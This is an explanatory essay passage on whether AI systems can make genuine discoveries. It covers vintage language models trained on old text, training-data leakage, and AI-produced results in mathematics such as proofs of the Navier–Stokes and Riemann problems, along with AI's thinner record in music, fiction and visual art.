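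The risk of error also grows the further a model goes beyond its data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from a statistical rule that I. J. Good published, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Under this rule, if 200 of the 1,000 facts in a random sample appear only once, roughly 20 percent of the next facts drawn will be new to the sample. Discoveries have to come from this unseen part, but so do many falsehoods, and the paper concludes that its mathematical boundary does not fully separate the two. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) shows what such falsehoods can look like. A model trained on Classical Chinese explained, in faultless grammar, that the internet was a matter of manufacturing quotas under the Qing dynasty.

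### Three models trained on old text

Several groups have now built vintage models, language models trained only on text from before a chosen date. Three of them are especially relevant to the 1911 test. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built one of the three, TypewriterLM, and compared it with the others:

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | School science questions | Past events recalled |
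|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 36.7% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 55.8% | 34.5% |

The science questions are multiple-choice, and guessing would score about 25 percent. The last column shows the share of historical events from before each model's cutoff that a version of that model trained to answer questions could date and describe correctly.

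Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is the only one of the three with reported attempts at Einstein's discoveries. After general training, it was trained further on physics texts. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, then underwent reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as radioactive decay. According to 张, Hla also gave the model the results of experiments on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and described Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in an accelerating lift. One output included the suggestion that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. The model mostly failed, repeating the language of old physics without following the connections.

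The thought experiment reveals much of the equivalence principle, so a model that lacked only the ability to make the leap should have made progress with it. GPT-1900 apparently also lacked the ability to work out the implications, so this failure does not specifically support Zahavy's argument.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training Talkie-1930 on English-language books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They suggest testing whether such a model could arrive at inventions from after 1930, such as the helicopter or the photocopier, but report no result. They tested whether vintage models like Talkie-1930 could learn to program in Python, a language from the 1990s, by giving each model a few examples and 100 chances at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they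 improved slowly with size.

All the correct programs were very short or made small changes to an example. In the best case, the model saw a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f". It wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse operations. It is a modest step beyond the training data, because although Python did not exist in 1930, old books do discuss codes and arithmetic.

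Luo and colleagues did not test TypewriterLM on discoveries either. They aimed to build a model with no knowledge from after its cutoff date and to measure how well they had succeeded. Almost 98 percent of its training text came from books in Harvard's library, all of it in English. Einstein published his early papers in German, so a fair 1911 test would need a model trained on German physics texts.

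### Text from after the cutoff

A vintage model is useful for testing discovery only if no later knowledge has leaked into its training data. Leaks are hard to prevent because libraries add notes to old books, publishers add modern introductions, and catalogues contain wrong dates. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM's training data included information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to journals that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. The catalogue listed each series under its first year, so later volumes were included. Some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany also leaked into Talkie-1930. In *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla acknowledges that the standard version of GPT-1900 includes some text from after 1900, and provides a stricter version without it.

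The measured leaks are small. TypewriterLM correctly dated and described only one of 1,168 events from after 1913. But it recalled only 6.2 percent, or about one in sixteen, of the events its training text was meant to cover. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, one correct answer suggests that about sixteen of the later events were in its training text. A larger model would recall more of them, so leakage becomes more serious as vintage models improve. For the 1911 test, a single modern footnote about curved space could spoil the result.

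Modern models can also leak knowledge into the model being trained during the later stages of training. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to rate Talkie's answers and converse with it, and an earlier version of Talkie trained this way spoke in lists, like a web article. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers that used words from the historical source, plus a few common words such as "the".

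Disguising a discovery might seem an easier way to test a modern model. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much recognition can matter. A model with 20 billion parameters had to identify which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. One pair concerned quasicrystals, whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats. The chemist Linus Pauling had insisted that they were ordinary crystals grown together. The test used three historical cases and two invented ones, with twelve attempts at each:

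| Case | Names given | Names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All | 87% | 48% |

With the names disguised, the model did no better overall than guessing. The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it was recalling the history. Relativity is an exception, since disguising the names made no difference. Either the model could judge that case on its merits, or the story is so familiar that changing the names did not hide it. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by testing a model that has read about Einstein thousands of times, which is why they build vintage models.

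### Why small models' failures say little about large ones

The vintage models are weak by current standards. Talkie-1930 scored 49.8 percent on a test of everyday common sense, while a 2019 version of GPT-2 scored 48.8 percent. GPT-2 could not have proved an open conjecture, but a later language model did so within seven years. A similarly weak model's failure to arrive at general relativity is therefore poor evidence about what a much stronger model could do.

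On *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 for historical knowledge, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Part of the difference comes from the quality of the old text rather than the design of the model. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine scans of old pages was only 30 percent as efficient as training on copies typed by people. Automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent.

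Building a bigger network would not be enough, because there is too little old text. DeepMind's scaling law has a term for the extra loss due to limited data. For TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens, this is

410.7/(54 billion)^0.28 = 0.41

Even an infinitely large network would have that extra loss. DeepMind's 2022 model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, had a total avoidable loss of only 0.25. This comparison is rough because the constants come from modern text and assume that the model reads everything once. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, which they think would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the systems that settled open problems in 2026.

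If a small vintage model with no leaks in its training data derived general relativity, that would be very strong evidence that deep learning can go far beyond its data, but a small model's failure would hardly change the odds.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another test that the strongest modern models could take. Researchers would invent an artificial world with hidden laws and ask the model to find a simple theory of it. No book describes that world, so the model could not have seen the answer in its training data. If models succeeded at this but still discovered no comparable theory about the real world, the reason might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated or too hard to test. But because researchers would choose the artificial world's laws, a model might succeed just by guessing what physicists consider a reasonable law.

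Even a perfect result on the 1911 test would not show that a model could win acceptance for a new theory. The examiners would recognise the right equations because physicists have accepted them for a century. In 1915 nobody could mark the theory that way, and Einstein and his supporters had to persuade other physicists that it was worth learning difficult mathematics for. Bilder's version, which includes movements in art and music, would be harder to mark. A model that had read nothing written since 1930 might describe a new kind of music as good as bebop but quite unlike it, and the examiners would have no original to compare it with.

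## What AI systems have produced in mathematics and the arts

Outside controlled tests, AI systems have produced things that no examiner could have known beforehand, first in games and then, on a much larger scale, in mathematics.

### From Go to open problems

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators at first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a person would play there. Professionals copied openings from later versions of the program, including early corner invasions that teachers used to discourage.

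Like Go, mathematics has a clear test of success, since a proof is either valid or not. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes short programs, the system scores their results, and the model then varies the best programs. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three colleagues had tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems by late May 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, thought an expert in the right field could have found any one of these results in a few months. His team took a day or two, though it lacked that expertise in many of the fields.

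AlphaEvolve later led five mathematicians to an unexpected pattern. They were studying how the different orderings of a pack of cards are related, and wanted examples that were as complicated as possible. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that about five lines were enough when the number of cards was a power of two. The group then discovered that the orderings formed cubes in many dimensions, a pattern that specialists had overlooked for 50 years. Nobody had asked AlphaEvolve for cubes, but it did not identify them itself. People had to see what was interesting in its output, much as Lenat had to recognise AM's lists of Ts as numbers.

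### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a large square grid with a spacing of 1, nearly every point has four others at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. Nearly every point also has twelve others at distance 5: four along the grid lines and, because 3² + 4² = 5², eight that are three steps away in one direction and four in the other. Shrinking the grid spacing to 1/5 turns this distance into 1 and gives about 6n pairs.

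Larger grids contain distances with even more such combinations, but the gain grows very slowly. Erdős thought the maximum was about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The exponent creeps down towards 1 as n grows. Most mathematicians agreed and tried to prove it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved them wrong by constructing arrangements with more than n^(1 + d) pairs, where d is a fixed number above zero. Alberto (2026), a newsletter writer who surveyed the year's results, reports that the model did this during routine evaluation, so people supplied the problem but not the approach.

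The new idea was to apply algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers, to a question about points and distances. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who thought the proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) argues that an expert in that theory could probably have found the counterexample too, but had no reason to look for it. These judgements are compatible, because connecting two distant subjects is what Boden calls combinational creativity, even if an expert could have done it earlier.

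The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, was settled on July 19. It concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches the area or volume around a point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is reversible close to that point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so no two points land in the same place. A spiral ramp in a car park shows why this needs proof. Seen from above, each short stretch of the ramp covers its own patch of ground, but cars on different floors can be over the same spot.

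Anthropic's Claude Fable found a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but that sends three different points to the same place. Checking this takes only algebra. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem, wanted to know why such a map exists. Tao thought it very unlikely that the example had been found by brute force, and he worked out part of the explanation in a long exchange with an OpenAI model.

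In August Claude produced another object that many experts had stopped expecting, a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. Mathematicians had been looking for one since 1947. Kakaes suggests in *Transformation* that they struggled partly because an influential 1996 paper had asserted that none could exist.

### Navier–Stokes and the results of October

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed at some point. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems and offered $1 million for the answer. According to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, the mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that these problems were "totally inaccessible to computers".

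On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that the answer is yes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents exchanged almost five million messages and found a proof in 88 hours, which cost several million dollars. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

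The main idea came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They stacked infinitely many layers of fluid motion, each well behaved, so that the combination reached infinite speed. The prize problem allows an outside force to push the fluid only if the force is smooth. In their construction, the forces for the separate layers were smooth but could add up to a rough one. The agents took the last and hardest step of this human-designed programme by finding a way to keep the total force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

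In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which is about how little space it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

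### How the Riemann proof works

A quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8 percent of the numbers up to a million. A standard formula estimates the number of primes up to any x. For a million it gives about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498, so the error is 129. If the hypothesis Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which for a million is 1,000.

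Riemann's own statement was about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. He supposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input where the function equals zero lies on the vertical line at 1/2. A zero to the right of the line would mean larger errors in the count of primes. On October 6, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros only in a strip at the far right. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he found with Claude.

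Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a related problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that was zero several times at each solution, as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution counts 20 times, there are at most 50 solutions.

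Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof gets a similar effect from theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain acts like one more repetition of a zero. Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X lifts for primes up to X, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish mathematicians.

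According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. These requirements are in tension. For example, a nonzero whole number that can be divided evenly by 2 twenty times is at least 1,048,576, so any limit on its size also limits its divisibility.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the whole argument into three steps:

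1. The chains of theta lifts put an upper limit on a certain sum over the primes, on stretches of the number line as far out as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of 1/2 would conflict with that limit, so there are none.
3. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry, so a zero at 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7. Since there are no zeros on the right, there are none on the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step.

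### Who did what, and who checked it

Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student. He chose the approach, tried it on a simpler problem, and guided Claude to a similar situation for the primes. Claude then "far outpaced" him. He admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics and that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". The work took about six weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or how much computing he used, so outsiders cannot say exactly what he and Claude each contributed. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

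Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without an ordinary paper. A small program called a kernel checks each step of a Lean proof. Programmers have written several kernels independently, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after it was published. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two kernels accepted the proof without errors.

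Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians care about, so people have to read the statement and decide. Rubinstein's page explains why the five theorems in the file express the hypothesis and its generalisation. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

### A proof before anyone understood it

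Kelly argued that if experts can understand a machine's proof, the machine has not massively surpassed them, and if they cannot understand it, it is not a proof. When the Riemann proof passed its first checks, nobody understood it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, told the Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew it was correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". Mathematicians still accepted that the hypothesis was true and congratulated Alpöge on proving it.

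Some mathematicians share Kelly's unease. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, but he was objecting to Alpöge's conduct, not disputing the proof. Eugenia Cheng goes further and doubts that the result is mathematics at all. In a comment reprinted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. Her comparison still accepts that the proof reaches its result. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago concluded that a proof and the understanding of it are now "two quite different things", according to another Hindustan Times article. Kelly is right that mathematicians want understanding above all, but they no longer treat it as a condition for having a proof.

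The dilemma also assumes that a proof is permanently either intelligible or unintelligible. Within two days, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explanation, written with the help of three AI systems, though it still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation with one essential bound missing. If someone fills these gaps, Kelly's definition would imply that Alpöge's file has become a proof without any change to its code.

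The quasi-Riemann proof tests the other half of the dilemma. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already worked through the proof. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found many ideas in it that people had "toyed with" but never put together, and he had not expected to see a proof in his lifetime. The experts' ability to follow the argument therefore doesn't show that people had been close to finding it.

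The full Riemann proof is less clear evidence that machines have surpassed people, because an expert steered Claude. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, has worked for almost twelve years on a completely different proof without AI. His draft of about 900 pages is incomplete, but Conrad, his former adviser, considers it credible and without major gaps, according to a news report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. If his proof is correct, Claude and Alpöge did something a person could also do alone, but did it much faster.

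### Exploration or transformation?

In March 2026 Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prized problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because mathematicians were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", or a new connection found between distant subjects. In Boden's terms, the first would be transformational creativity and the second combinational. In October Tao still guessed that a proof might not come until about 2050.

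So far the evidence suggests that the proof connects existing tools in new ways. Its main tools, including theta lifts, already existed, and Rubinstein has listed the published results it uses. Alpöge considers one idea in his simpler problem "new and shocking", but he expects others to find a much shorter argument. Keating's first impression was of "completely different ingredients" from those in the quasi-Riemann proof. His Oxford colleague James Maynard thought it too early to say how much was a conceptual breakthrough. Tao later said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" and compared the work to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

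Later work could change this judgement. If mathematicians start using long chains of theta lifts on problems that have nothing to do with primes, or build a general theory around them and teach it to students, the proof will have changed the field's methods. One early sign came on November 29, when the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to zeta functions for other number systems. That version assumes three outside results, which someone still has to check against the published theorems. It is also a modest test, because the new problems are closely related to the original one.

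A stronger test may take a very long time, because a new theory, like a new kind of music, can look like a failure for decades. Patel notes in *Terence Tao* that Copernicus's model of the solar system at first made worse predictions than the older model it later replaced.

Posing good questions is another part of changing a field. In August Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", and that its attempts on other major problems had failed. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about five weeks later, which made the remark about failed attempts out of date, but what he said about branches and conjectures has held up better. Buzzard had called machines' questions "abysmal" in July, and the year's famous proofs all answered questions that people had asked. These proofs easily meet the standard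 definition of creativity and fulfil Simon and Newell's 1957 prediction of an important new theorem, but nobody has yet shown that any of them is transformational.

### Music, fiction and visual art

The record in the arts is much thinner. The clearest cases date from 2025 and involve three musical acts, all working in familiar styles. In July, a band called the Velvet Sundown had about a million monthly listeners on Spotify when its makers acknowledged using AI to compose and sing. In November, "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads. Few people still buy downloads, so about 3,000 sales were enough. At about the same time, Xania Monet, an AI singer with lyrics by the Mississippi poet Telisha Jones, reached one of Billboard's radio charts.

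The streaming service Deezer reported in 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 entirely AI-made tracks a day, roughly a third of new uploads, but that these tracks accounted for only about 0.5 percent of listening. The comparison is a little unfair, since most new songs by people also find few listeners. Still, AI has so far changed the amount of music available more than what people choose to hear.

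Critics have disagreed about AI fiction. In March 2025, Sam Altman published a short story about grief written by an unreleased OpenAI model. The novelist Jeanette Winterson called it beautiful and moving, while other writers found it empty. In the best-known prize case, Rie Qudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, said that about 5 percent of her novel came directly from ChatGPT. In the summer of 2026, Alberto, who writes essays for a living and so is not a neutral judge, wondered why models that could do superhuman mathematics wrote "terrible essays". He could still present an AI winning a Pulitzer Prize as an imaginary nightmare.

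Mathematicians also complained about the models' writing. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who worked with Alpöge on fluid equations, said the first AI proof he received was the most horrendous he had ever read. A specialist said the paper on the six-dimensional sphere was so poorly written that it would take a while to check. Alpöge wrote that a prose version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages of "slop", although Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later said he had been joking about its length. The experiment with 50 authors suggests that different training might fix much of this.

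In visual art, Christie's held an auction devoted to AI art in February and March 2025. Thousands of artists signed a letter asking the auction house to cancel it, but it brought in about $729,000. The works were by people who use AI as a medium, such as Refik Anadol, so the prices are weak evidence of what machines can create. The year's most popular AI pictures imitated the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli. Users made them from their photographs with a new image generator that OpenAI put into ChatGPT that March.

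The closest thing to a visual style that originated in a neural network dates from 2015, when Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google, made an image-recognition network exaggerate whatever it detected in a picture. Clouds and buildings filled with eyes and dogs' faces, a look nobody had designed. Some artists took it up, but it soon became a novelty. It is hard to name a later style or movement that artists credit to an AI.

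Such gaps in the record are weaker evidence against AI creativity in art than in mathematics. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public list of solutions to Erdős's problems, but there is no comparable list of new artistic styles. Some artists may also hide their use of AI, and the first works in a new style might look bad.

### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The contrast between a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a minor download hit fits that description well. There is a similar gap within mathematics, where models are better at proving theorems than at explaining them or choosing which questions to ask. The three researchers still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

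Even people alarmed by the Riemann proof tend to connect it with work that can be checked. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would include much of AI research, but not composing a symphony.

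Companies also publicise successes more than failures. Tao warned that AI's mathematical results were "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The AlphaEvolve study is unusually informative because it reports how all 67 problems turned out. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants ten unpublished research questions chosen in advance, and AI models solved more than half. For OpenAI's 706 results, there is no comparable count of the problems attempted. If the company's models had attempted 1,000 problems, their success rate would be 71 percent, but with 100,000 attempts it would be less than 1 percent.

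Unreported failures do not weaken the evidence that AI can prove a famous conjecture, because one valid proof is enough. They matter much more for estimating how likely it is to succeed on the next problem. In music, even a single success is hard to interpret, because one streaming service receives 50,000 AI tracks every day, and a few would probably reach some chart even if nearly all the others were poor.
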